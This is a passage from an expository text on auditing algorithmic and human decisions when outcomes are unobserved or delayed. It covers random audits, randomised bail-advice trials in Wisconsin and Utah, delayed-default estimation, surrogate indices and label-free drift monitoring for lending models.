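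Shrinking the sample weakens estimates for small groups the most. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. In December 2025, IRS officials told GAO that the programme's data had low coverage of incomes above $5 million. The IRS is exploring ways to fill such gaps with ordinary examinations, but it chooses returns for those because they look suspicious, so the estimates would again need correcting for selection.

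Random selection also cannot reveal underpayment that examiners miss. For 2014 to 2016, an adjustment for missed underpayment raised the IRS estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half the total comes from a statistical model. The evidence is also old, since the projection for 2022 still relied on examinations of returns from 2014 to 2016 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

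Researchers can also use random records to study questions that nobody had in mind when the records were collected. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random examinations from 2010 to 2014 to test new ways of selecting tax returns, and found that more flexible classification models shifted examinations from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

### Exploration in hiring and lending

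An employer learns whether an applicant is worth hiring only after an interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large US company that rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. It compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other, an exploratory algorithm, uses the most optimistic plausible estimate of that chance, so between two applicants with the same prediction, it picks the one whose prediction is less certain.

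| Who chooses the interviewees | Share hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploratory algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

By these estimates, exploration yields about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard algorithm, but still far more than the recruiters achieved. The company never used either algorithm. The researchers used past records and estimated outcomes for applicants the company had not interviewed by reweighting the outcomes of similar applicants it had interviewed. This method is more defensible here than in a bail court, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the researchers. Being hired is also a proxy for being good at the job, since it depends on the company's later judgement.

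The working-paper version, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), *Hiring as Exploration*, includes an extension in which exploratory algorithms were also better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time. But this kind of exploration does not replace random approval in an audit. The algorithm uses a fixed rule to pick applicants whose quality is uncertain, so the applicants it passes over have no chance of an interview, and weighting the results cannot make them represent those applicants.

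The lender Monedo approved 1,967 loans at random in Spain, and roughly 530 more of them went bad than if it had approved the same number in the ordinary way. Kozodoi and colleagues used these loans to test corrections to credit scores. Monedo drew from all applicants, including very risky ones, which helps to test a credit score at every level of risk but is an expensive way to settle a dispute about one group.

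### Objections to deciding by lottery

Random approval treats similar people differently for reasons unrelated to their merits. A partial reply is that chance already decides many cases, because some applicants get a lenient officer and others a strict one. An open lottery at least gives people in the same group the same odds. Avoiding randomness does not guarantee equal treatment either. Wei points out that when a cut-off tightens over time, early applicants get the benefit of the doubt that later ones are denied.

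The unfairness of a random draw is easier to accept if the draw can only help people. A lender can reverse some denials at random without refusing anyone it would have approved. This also avoids a legal difficulty with US law, which entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, because those who lose the draw are still refused for the loan officer's original reasons. When places are limited, as with job interviews, the draw hurts someone because each applicant chosen at random displaces another.

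A loan can also harm the person who receives it. A borrower who defaults may lose savings and find it harder to borrow again, and US rules require mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. Limiting the lottery to applicants near the cut-off largely meets this objection. In the loan example, the algorithm already rates all 1,000 disputed applicants as acceptable risks, so the lender isn't lending to anyone it strongly expects to default. However, the lender then learns nothing about applicants further from the cut-off.

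The lender can also limit its losses by offering smaller loans. But people may repay $500 when they would have defaulted on $10,000, so repayment of the smaller loan is only a proxy for repayment of the one the lender denied.

Releasing defendants at random is harder to justify, because the people most at risk are potential victims who have no say. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomisation unacceptable or unethical in practice, since it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, and say that randomness in criminal justice needs a wider ethical debate. A court could limit random selection to borderline defendants without violent charges, and use it only to release people. It could also require supervision, but defendants may behave better under supervision than they would without it, so the results might not apply to unsupervised release. If some judges already release nearly everyone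 in the group, comparing judges may make random release unnecessary.

Tax agencies learn whether a return is accurate by examining it, which taxpayers want to avoid. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that random examinations burden honest taxpayers. An agency can reduce that burden and still get an unbiased estimate by examining riskier returns more often, as long as every return has some known chance of being examined.

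The same conflict can arise in medicine, with much more at stake. Treatment can hide whether a sepsis alarm was right, so testing the alarm by random draw would mean withholding care from patients whose doctors think they need it. That is unacceptable for a patient in clear danger, however small the share of patients drawn. Researchers generally randomise treatment only when experts are unsure whether it helps, and normally with the patient's consent. If the missing fact is a diagnosis, the hospital can instead offer extra tests to randomly chosen patients who would not otherwise have had them. This is easy to defend for a blood test, but an invasive heart examination carries its own risks, so the draw should include only patients whose doctors are unsure whether to order one.

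## Running a trial in which only some decisions get the algorithm's advice

A court that will not release defendants at random can still randomize which of its judges' decisions come with an algorithm's recommendation. In the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, a person makes every decision using the information they normally use, and a random draw determines, case by case, whether that person also sees the recommendation. The auditor runs the algorithm on every case but shows the result to the decision-maker in only one half, or arm, of the trial. Nobody has to approve a case they would rather deny, so the design suits decisions that the law reserves for people.

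### Measuring a change in error when neither error is known

Suppose a lender puts 1,000 applications in each arm.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 600 | −30 |
| Approved and defaulted (false approvals) | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Denied | 300 | 350 | +50 |
| Denied, would have repaid (false denials) | unknown | unknown | +30 |

The number of false denials is unknown in both arms, yet the auditor can work out the change. Because chance formed the arms, each contains about the same number of applicants who would repay a loan. The officers either approve or deny each of these people, so if 30 fewer of them got loans in the arm with advice, 30 more of them were turned away. In symbols,

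P(Y = 0) = P(D = 1, Y = 0) + P(D = 0, Y = 0)

The left side is the same in both arms. The first term on the right is the share of good approvals, which the lender can count, and any fall in it means an equal rise in the second term, the share of false denials. Therefore

change in loss = change in P(D = 1, Y = 1) − ℓ × change in P(D = 1, Y = 0)

If ℓ = 1, advice lowers the loss by 2 points through fewer defaults and raises it by 3 points through more false denials, so the officers' share of wrong decisions rises by 1 point. If ℓ = 0.5, the additional false denials add only 1.5 points, so advice lowers the loss by half a point. Advice leaves the loss unchanged when ℓ is two-thirds.

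The auditor still doesn't know how often the officers were wrong in either arm. Without advice, they were wrong in 7% of cases if none of the people they denied would have repaid, and in 37% if all of them would have. With advice, the figures are 8% and 38%. Whatever the true error rates are, the rate with advice is one percentage point higher.

We used the same arithmetic earlier to compare a lenient loan officer with a strict one. In this trial, the same officers work in both arms, so differences between officers cannot explain the result.

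D’Amour points out that an organisation may already collect the figures it needs. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed comparing systems by their approval rate and by the share of all cases that are false approvals, and the change in loss is a combination of the two:

change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × change in false approvals − ℓ × change in approval rate

With ℓ = 1, that is 2 × (−2) + 5, or 1 point, as before. Managers are more likely to watch the default rate among approved loans, but that would be misleading here. It falls from 10% to 7.7%, which looks like a success whatever the cost ratio.

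A trial needs many cases to detect changes this small. With 1,000 applications in each arm and ℓ = 1, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 2.7 points, so a one-point rise is weak evidence of a real change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of one point, a trial would need roughly 58,000 applications in each arm. Adjusting for credit scores and other recorded facts, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimator does, reduces the noise.

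### What the comparison assumes

The calculation requires that advice affect repayment only by changing the decision, so that the same applicant, if approved, is equally likely to repay in either arm. An officer who sees a high risk score might approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the extra cost might push the borrower into default. The auditor would then blame the officer's judgement for a default that the loan's terms caused. A lender running such a trial should fix its loan terms in advance and keep the scores from the staff who collect late payments.

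An officer who sees recommendations on half of the applications may also learn to anticipate them on the other half. The arm without advice then no longer represents how officers decided before they had the algorithm, and the measured effect will probably be too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only each defendant's first arrest during the trial, which keeps advice about a person from influencing a later decision about the same person, but judges can still learn general lessons from the advice.

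*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Wisconsin records to study how the estimated effect of advice depends on the way cases are shared among judges. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials in which people see an algorithm's output repeatedly. A simple precaution is to randomise officers instead of applications, so that some officers never see the advice. This makes the result much less precise, because a lender with thousands of applications may have only twenty officers.

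### Comparing the algorithm itself with the officers

The trial has no arm in which the algorithm decides alone. As with ordinary records, applicants whom only the algorithm would approve have no outcomes, so the auditor can only bound the difference between the algorithm and the officers. But the bounds are narrower than with ordinary records, because each arm provides outcomes that are missing from the other.

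Suppose the algorithm would approve 700 of the 1,000 applicants in each arm. The officers approved most of these 700, but not all.

| Of the 700 the algorithm would approve | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved, repaid | 500 | 545 |
| Officers approved, defaulted | 40 | 35 |
| Officers denied, outcome unknown | 160 | 120 |

The two groups of 700 differ only by chance. Since 545 people in the second group repaid, about 545 or more in the first group would also have repaid if given loans, even though the officers there lent to only 500. By the same reasoning, at least 40 people in each group would default. That accounts for 585 of the 700 people in each group and leaves 115 whose outcomes are unknown, fewer than if we used either group's data alone.

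Without advice, the officers also approved 700 applicants, and 70 of them defaulted. The algorithm therefore does better than the officers if fewer than 70 of its own 700 would default. That number is between 40 and 200 based on the first arm alone, and between 40 and 155 based on both arms. With ℓ = 1, the algorithm's share of wrong decisions is then between 6 percentage points lower and 17 points higher than the officers'. The upper limit was 26 points higher with the first arm alone. The trial still doesn't show whether the algorithm or the officers make fewer wrong decisions.

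The auditor can't simply add up what the two arms reveal, because the 500 who repaid in one arm and the 545 in the other may be mostly the same kinds of people. As D'Amour explains, the overlap is unknown because each application went through only one arm. The auditor can sometimes narrow the range by repeating the calculation within groups of similar applicants, because the more revealing arm may differ from group to group. But small groups make the estimates noisier, and the auditor may pick the wrong arm.

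The method works for any algorithm that can run on the files, including one that nobody had built when the trial took place.

### The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the Dane County study as the first randomised field trial of how risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The study used the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on a defendant's age and criminal record. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

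Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. Judges departed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they did not see the score and in 24.5% when they did. In most of these disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge did not require it. The share of defendants released without cash bail was nearly the same in the two arms, at 74.8% and 74.4%, so the advice changed which defendants had to post bail more than how many did.

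The algorithm's advice made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, or to false approvals or false denials separately. The same was true among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. However, with about 945 cases in each arm, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of two or three percentage points.

The comparison with the score alone gave a clearer result. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges demanded it in 25%. Following the score automatically would have produced significantly more false denials, meaning cash bail for people who would not have misbehaved without it. The difference in false approvals was generally not significant. The importance of the extra false denials depends on ℓ, the harm of a false denial relative to that of a false approval, so the researchers calculated the values of ℓ at which the judges were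 clearly better than the score. The last column of the table converts these values to ℓ/(1 + ℓ), the level of risk above which demanding bail does less expected harm than release.

| Misconduct | Judges clearly better if ℓ is at least | Risk that would justify bail at that ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 | 62% |
| New crime | 1.78 | 64% |
| New violent crime | 0.35 | 26% |

Below these values, the comparison was inconclusive. The score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

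The ratios make the result less favorable to the judges than it first appears. Setting ℓ at 1.78 for new crime means demanding bail only from defendants who are at least 64% likely to offend, in a county where about 25% did. The trial doesn't settle the comparison for anyone who would demand bail at lower risks. The threshold for violent crime, 26%, is easier to accept but still high for something that happened in 5% of cases. The introduction to Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint says that the score alone also made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates when both kinds of mistake count equally. Counting them equally means setting ℓ at 1, and the ratio for missed court dates is 1.63, so the cost ratios support that statement only for violent crime.

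The researchers also searched for types of cases in which advice helped. The best simple rule they found was to show judges the score only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. This rule would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

These results are poor evidence about algorithms in general. A points system uses far less information than the algorithm in the New York bail study, which researchers trained on a large set of local cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested one alternative, Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, using the same facts as the score. Its recommendations also led to more false denials than the judges' decisions. But Llama 3 is much less capable than current models, and the prompt asked for the decision before the explanation, so the model could not use written reasoning to reach its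 decision.

### What the full trial found

The 1,891 cases were interim data, about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the complete trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and then followed them for two years. It compares what happened to defendants in the two arms instead of estimating the judges' errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues' list of related papers up to 2026 includes none that estimates those errors from the complete data.

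The advice moved decisions towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for instance, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the arm with advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arms also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

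Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The score may not have separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones very well, since people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

If that estimate is right, bail changes the behaviour of very few defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct even for risky defendants, who would offend under either decision. Most of the "correct" demands for bail would then have prevented no crime, and judges could make fewer mistakes by this measure without any fall in crime.

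Two details of the trial may also have affected the comparison between its arms. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score whenever the judge did, so the trial measured the effect of advice on the whole hearing. A lawyer could also have told a defendant about a high score, which might have changed the defendant's behaviour. Judges could also attach conditions to release, such as monitoring or drug testing, but the analysis of errors leaves these conditions out. Any benefit from them could be mistaken for better judgement about whom to release, as with the treatment orders of the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

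### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing, so defendants could not know whether the judge had seen the score. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officers' sworn accounts.

The score recommended release without bail for about 65% of defendants, but judges released only 18% without bail when they did not see the score. The published counts are enough to apply the method described above. The table scales them to 1,000 defendants in each arm and counts new arrests within two years.

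| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new arrest | 161 | 206 |
| Released without bail, new arrest | 22 | 30 |
| Given cash bail or held in jail | 817 | 764 |

Advice led to 45 more good releases and 8 more bad ones, so it reduced the loss if ℓ is above about 0.2. Allowing for chance, the improvement is clear if ℓ is at least about 0.4. With ℓ = 1, the share of wrong decisions fell by nearly 4 percentage points.

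The same tool that made no detectable difference in Wisconsin therefore seems to have helped in Utah, at least for anyone who thinks needless bail does substantial harm. This is probably because the judges differed. Those in Dane County were already more lenient than the score recommended, while those in Utah were far harsher, and the advice moved them towards release. A lender should likewise be cautious about relying on another bank's trial of the same software, because its own officers may make different mistakes.

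The Utah figures also allow a comparison that doesn't depend on what would have happened after release. Among all defendants, including those who had to post bail, about 16% were arrested again in the arm without advice and 17% in the arm with it. Chance could easily produce that gap. Judges with advice released about 5 more people in every 100 without bail, with no detectable rise in total arrests. An auditor can make this comparison whenever denied cases also have outcomes, and should report it beside the first.

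Imai and colleagues build this idea into their measure of a good decision. Besides the safe, preventable and risky defendants described earlier, they allow for a "backlash" group, people who would be arrested again only if the judge demanded bail. This could happen if someone who couldn't pay was jailed and lost their job. A measure based only on behaviour after release treats these people the same as safe defendants, although demanding bail would lead to a new arrest. The new measure sets separate penalties for bail, crimes after bail and crimes after release, and can add another for bail that turns out to be needless.

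Random assignment is enough to compare the two arms by this measure when judges have only two options. To evaluate the score alone or design a new rule, the researchers also assume that the recorded facts include everything that affects both the judge's decision and the outcome. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the papers the judges read. In their results, the more weight someone gives to the harm of cash bail, the more often judges with advice do better than judges without it.

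## Auditing when outcomes arrive late or never

The researchers in the Wisconsin bail trial had to follow defendants for two years. A lender that makes five-year loans may have to wait longer, and it keeps approving loans in the meantime.

An outcome can be missing for three reasons. It may not be known yet, because a borrower could still default or a patient could still relapse. It may go unrecorded because the person left the records, for example by moving to another hospital. Statisticians call both kinds "censored", meaning that the auditor knows only that nothing had happened by a certain date. The third reason is that nobody will ever be able to record the outcome, such as whether a denied applicant would have repaid. Waiting helps only in the first case. In the second, the auditor needs an assumption about the people who left. In the third, the auditor needs a method such as approving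 some applicants at random or, failing that, expert judgement.

### Why recent decisions look better than they are

Suppose a lender made 1,000 loans three years ago, of which 50 defaulted, and 3,000 more six months ago. The new loans are worse, and 7% will eventually default. If 30% of defaults show within six months, 63 of the new loans have defaulted so far. The lender's overall default rate is 113/4,000, or 2.8%, down from 5% before it made the new loans. Lending seems to have improved because the calculation counts every loan that has not defaulted yet as a success. The faster the lender grows, the younger its loans are on average and the better its record looks.

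Something similar happened in US car lending in 2014. An official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned that growth in the volume of car loans had obscured their delinquency and loss rates (Banking Exchange, *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC*). Delinquencies of 60 days had still risen 8.6% in a year.

Counting only finished loans, by contrast, overstates the default rate. A default ends a loan early, while a borrower who pays on time keeps it open for years, so after six months nearly every finished loan may be a default. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate from the outcomes received so far is biased if the delay, or which outcomes arrive, depends on the outcome or on the system's decision. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date.

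The simplest correction is to group loans into cohorts by month of approval and compare the cohorts at the same age. In the example, 2.1% of the new loans had defaulted by the age of six months, compared with 1.5% of the old ones, a difference the overall rate had hidden.

### Estimating the outcomes still to come

A survival curve shows the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened at each point in follow-up, and it can use data from people who leave the records partway. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients. In the first year 100 relapse, and at the end of that year 400 of the others move away. Of the 500 who remain, 50 relapse in the second year.

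Counting everyone who moved away as relapse-free gives a relapse rate of 150/1,000, or 15%. Leaving them out gives 150/600, or 25%, which is too high because it drops 400 people who got through the first year without relapsing but keeps everyone who relapsed that year. The survival method multiplies the chances of getting through each year without relapsing: 900/1,000 × 450/500 = 0.81, so an estimated 19% relapse within two years.

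This assumes that the patients who left had the same second-year risk as those who stayed. If sicker patients moved to be near a specialist, 19% is too low. With no assumption about the patients who left, the rate could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. An auditor should also check what "left" means in the file. A loan might be recorded as having left because the borrower repaid it early, which is a known good outcome, or because the lender sold it, in which case the outcome is unknown.

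Online advertisers developed another approach, because a customer may buy something up to a month after seeing an advertisement. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) is the origin of what are now called delayed-feedback models. They estimate two things from the recorded facts of each case: the chance p that the event will ever happen, and S(t), the chance that an event which is going to happen has not happened by age t. For a case with no event so far,

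P(event still to come) = p × S(t) / [1 − p + p × S(t)]

If 5% of loans eventually default and 30% of those defaults show by month six, S(6) is 0.7, and a loan that hasn't defaulted by then still has a 3.6% chance of defaulting. Once 90% of defaults have shown, the chance is 0.5%. The auditor can therefore count a young loan as a fraction of a default, equal to that chance, instead of treating it as repaid or excluding it.

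Chapelle assumed that delays follow a simple exponential curve. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, estimated the curve's shape from the data and predicted purchases better on real advertising records. Another approach, which *MTL-MHOL* (2026) credits to Yasui and colleagues, is to treat the records as if they stopped at an earlier date and count how many of the cases with no event by then had one later. These counts are used to calculate weights for correcting today's records.

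All these methods require some cohorts old enough to show the usual delay, and they assume that the delay stays the same. Early data alone cannot show whether more loans will default or defaults are just happening sooner. For example, a default rate of 2.1% at six months implies an eventual rate of 7% if the usual 30% of defaults have occurred by then, but only 5% if 42% have.

The pace at which outcomes arrive does change in practice. A US Education Department audit of student loans, *Audit to Determine if Cohort Default Rates Provide Sufficient Information on Defaults*, looked at borrowers who defaulted within a three-year period. In the 1996 cohort, 70.1% of them defaulted in the first two years, compared with 61.6% in the 1999 cohort. A projection of the 1999 cohort's three-year defaults from its first two years, based on the 1996 pace, would have been about 12% too low.

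### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose a lender approves 500 loans a month, 5% eventually default, and 30% of defaults show by month six. Each monthly cohort then has an average of 7.5 defaults at six months. If the eventual default rate rises to 7%, the average becomes 10.5. The difference of three is about one standard deviation, so an auditor could easily mistake it for chance. While the first cohort at the higher rate was reaching six months, the lender approved six more cohorts. The seven cohorts contain 3,500 loans and will eventually produce 70 more defaults than at the old rate.

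The auditor can combine cohorts, but must decide how old each should be before including it. Waiting longer reveals more defaults per cohort, so the auditor needs fewer cohorts, but each takes longer to be ready. The table shows how long the auditor must wait for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 7%, using a single test with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. It assumes that 5% of a cohort's eventual defaults appear each month until all have appeared.

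| Age at which each cohort counts | Cohorts needed | Months from the change to detection | Extra defaults eventually, from loans approved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 17 | 180 |
| 6 months | 8 | 13 | 140 |
| 9 months | 5 | 13 | 140 |
| 12 months | 4 | 15 | 160 |
| 18 months | 3 | 20 | 210 |
| Every cohort, at whatever age it has reached | 10 | 9 | 100 |

A moderate wait is better than a short or a long one. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves a related result about training software. When the total time for collecting data is fixed, waiting a moderate time can work better than using only the outcomes that arrive immediately. But the method in the last row of the table is better than any single waiting period, because it counts every default as soon as it happens and compares the total with what is normal for cohorts of those ages. However, it relies on the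 whole delay curve, including the first few months, when a change in how quickly staff record defaults could look like a change in risk.

Other fields have much shorter delays. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a widely used advertising dataset, 58.7% of purchases came within a day. Even there, waiting 30 days for complete outcomes leaves an advertiser with a badly outdated model.

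### Early measurements in place of later outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later one. A lender might judge its decisions by the payments missed in the first three months instead of waiting to see which loans default. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the later outcome. They build the prediction from data on other people whose early and late outcomes are both known, apply it to everyone in a trial, and compare the average prediction in the two arms.

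Suppose a lender uses new software to choose repayment schedules for a random half of its approved borrowers. Among older loans, 40% of borrowers who missed an early payment defaulted, compared with 3% of the others. In the trial, 10% of borrowers on the standard schedule miss an early payment, but only 5% of those on the software's schedules do. Using the default rates from the older loans, the lender predicts that 6.7% of the first group and 4.9% of the second will default, so the software appears to prevent nearly two defaults per 100 loans.

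This calculation requires assignment to the two arms to be as good as random, which the lender's draw ensures. It also requires surrogacy, meaning that borrowers with the same early payments and recorded facts must have the same risk of default in both arms. The schedule must therefore affect default only through what the early measurements capture. Finally, it requires comparability, meaning that early payments must predict default in the trial as they did among the older loans.

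Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial with 5,445 participants had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to link early and late outcomes. The table compares the surrogate index with assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

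| Early results used | Surrogate index | Assuming the early effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 9 months | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 18 months | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 years | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the true effect, while the simple method's estimate was nearly twice as large. But the researchers could tell that 18 months was enough only because they had all nine years. Their data also contradicted comparability, since people with the same early results had somewhat different long-term employment in Riverside than elsewhere. Without that assumption, the 18-month data were consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. Without the surrogacy assumption, the range was −18.6 to 12.4. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measurements that have predicted long-term effects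 in several past studies, which seems a better basis for trust than one success.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report a larger test over a much shorter period in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 14 days of data from 200 experiments at Netflix to predict the results at 63 days. The predictions matched the 63-day results about 95% of the time on whether a change had a clear effect. That figure overstates how well the method works, presumably because most changes had no clear effect. The 14-day predictions missed up to 35% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching.

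A worse failure is the surrogate paradox, in which a decision improves the early measurement but worsens the later outcome. Suppose the repayment software mostly chose low initial payments that rise sharply after a year. Few borrowers miss a payment in the first three months, but 8% of those who miss none default later, instead of 3%. The default rate on the software's schedules is then 9.6%, compared with 6.7% on the standard schedule. Because the surrogate index predicted 4.9%, the lender would have adopted software that causes about three extra defaults per 100 loans.

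A close correlation between the early and late outcomes does not prevent this, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out. Borrowers with unstable incomes may miss early payments and also default later. Text-message reminders could prevent the missed payments without making anyone's income more stable, and a surrogate index would then wrongly predict fewer defaults. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden common causes of this kind make surrogate estimates too high. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives the example of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which looked effective on a surrogate but had no effect on the outcome that mattered.

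Researchers have identified conditions that rule out the paradox. But as *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes, a completed study shows only whether the paradox occurred in that study, and the auditor needs to know whether it will occur in a new one. A surrogate is therefore most trustworthy when the new decision resembles those in past studies. A surrogate also can't help if nobody has ever recorded the later outcome, because there are then no data linking the two.

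### Estimating accuracy before any outcome arrives

Software that gives each applicant a probability of default can be used to estimate its own mistakes on the day it decides. If the probabilities are calibrated, so that 5% of the applicants given a 5% risk really would default, then

expected false approvals = sum of predicted risks over approved cases

expected false denials = sum of (1 − predicted risk) over denied cases

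*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the equivalent formulas from NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. If the software approves 500 loans with an average predicted risk of 5%, the auditor expects 25 false approvals. An auditor can also reweight older cases to match the current mix of applicants, as in the earlier example of a new branch. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume the same recorded facts still indicate the same risk.

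These estimates can be useful when that assumption is true. In benchmark results from *ALSA* (2025), accuracy estimates based on a model's average confidence were off by about 5 to 8 percentage points on three altered versions of a standard set of images. Better methods often came within 1 to 5 points. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each category, because models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. Across 6,572 test settings in six tasks, their method cut the error of such estimates by 43% for real-world classification, compared with earlier methods. They mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, so their results may not apply when a recession makes the same loan applicants riskier.

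Lenders also watch for shifts in the applications themselves. The most common monitor in financial services, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band with the share in an earlier period:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Lenders typically treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. If the share of applicants in the riskier of two credit-score bands rises from 40% to 70%, the index is 0.38. But the index is zero if the risk of default doubles in both bands while their shares stay the same.

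Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this blind spot on 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 11 years. Four monitors tracked the applications, the risk scores, and the model's uncertainty and confidence. They responded when Solozobov altered the applications, but showed exactly zero change in every period when only the relation between applications and defaults was altered. This was inevitable because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Refining these methods cannot remove the blind spot without adding outcomes or an assumption about how risk changes.

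Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on two chest X-ray models under 30 kinds of image alteration. A monitor of the models' internal representation of each image raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. In six further tests, the researchers altered the internal representation in a way that could not affect the outputs. The representation monitor raised an alarm every time, and the output monitor never did. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to ignore harmless shifts by looking for disagreement between models, and report few false alarms.

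Monitoring real outcomes avoids the blind spot but brings back the delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm based on real outcomes in simulations. When outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after a model began to deteriorate, but with a year's delay it never went off during the simulated period.

### Setting the waiting period and an interim stopping rule

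An auditor should begin with the oldest cohorts, plot how many of their defaults had appeared by each month, and decide what rise in the default rate would change the lender's decision. A table like the one above then shows how long a rise of that size would take to detect. If more extra defaults could build up by then than the lender can accept, the lender should approve fewer loans until the first results arrive, because a better test will not shorten the delay by much.

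As with random approvals, the rule for stopping early must account for repeated checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal statistical tests in monitoring medical software, and the same reasoning applies to loans. The next table gives a rule for the lender with 500 loans a month, using every cohort approved since the software was introduced. The thresholds keep the chance of at least one false alarm below 2.5% across the three checks.

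| Months since introduction | Defaults expected at a 5% eventual rate | Defaults expected at 7% | Stop and investigate at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 | 37 | 40 |
| 9 | 56 | 79 | 76 |
| 12 | 98 | 137 | 123 |

If the rate has risen to 7%, this rule has about a one-in-three chance of catching it at six months, two-in-three by nine months and nearly nine-in-ten by twelve. Passing the six-month check is therefore weak evidence that the software is working well. The lender should write down in advance what stopping will involve, such as returning to the previous system or sending every approval to an officer.

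Surrogates and input monitors are best used to trigger an earlier investigation. A jump in missed payments is a good reason to look at recent loans before month six, but because of the surrogate paradox, auditors should not cancel a check when missed payments fall. A stable mix of applicants is also no evidence that their risk is stable.

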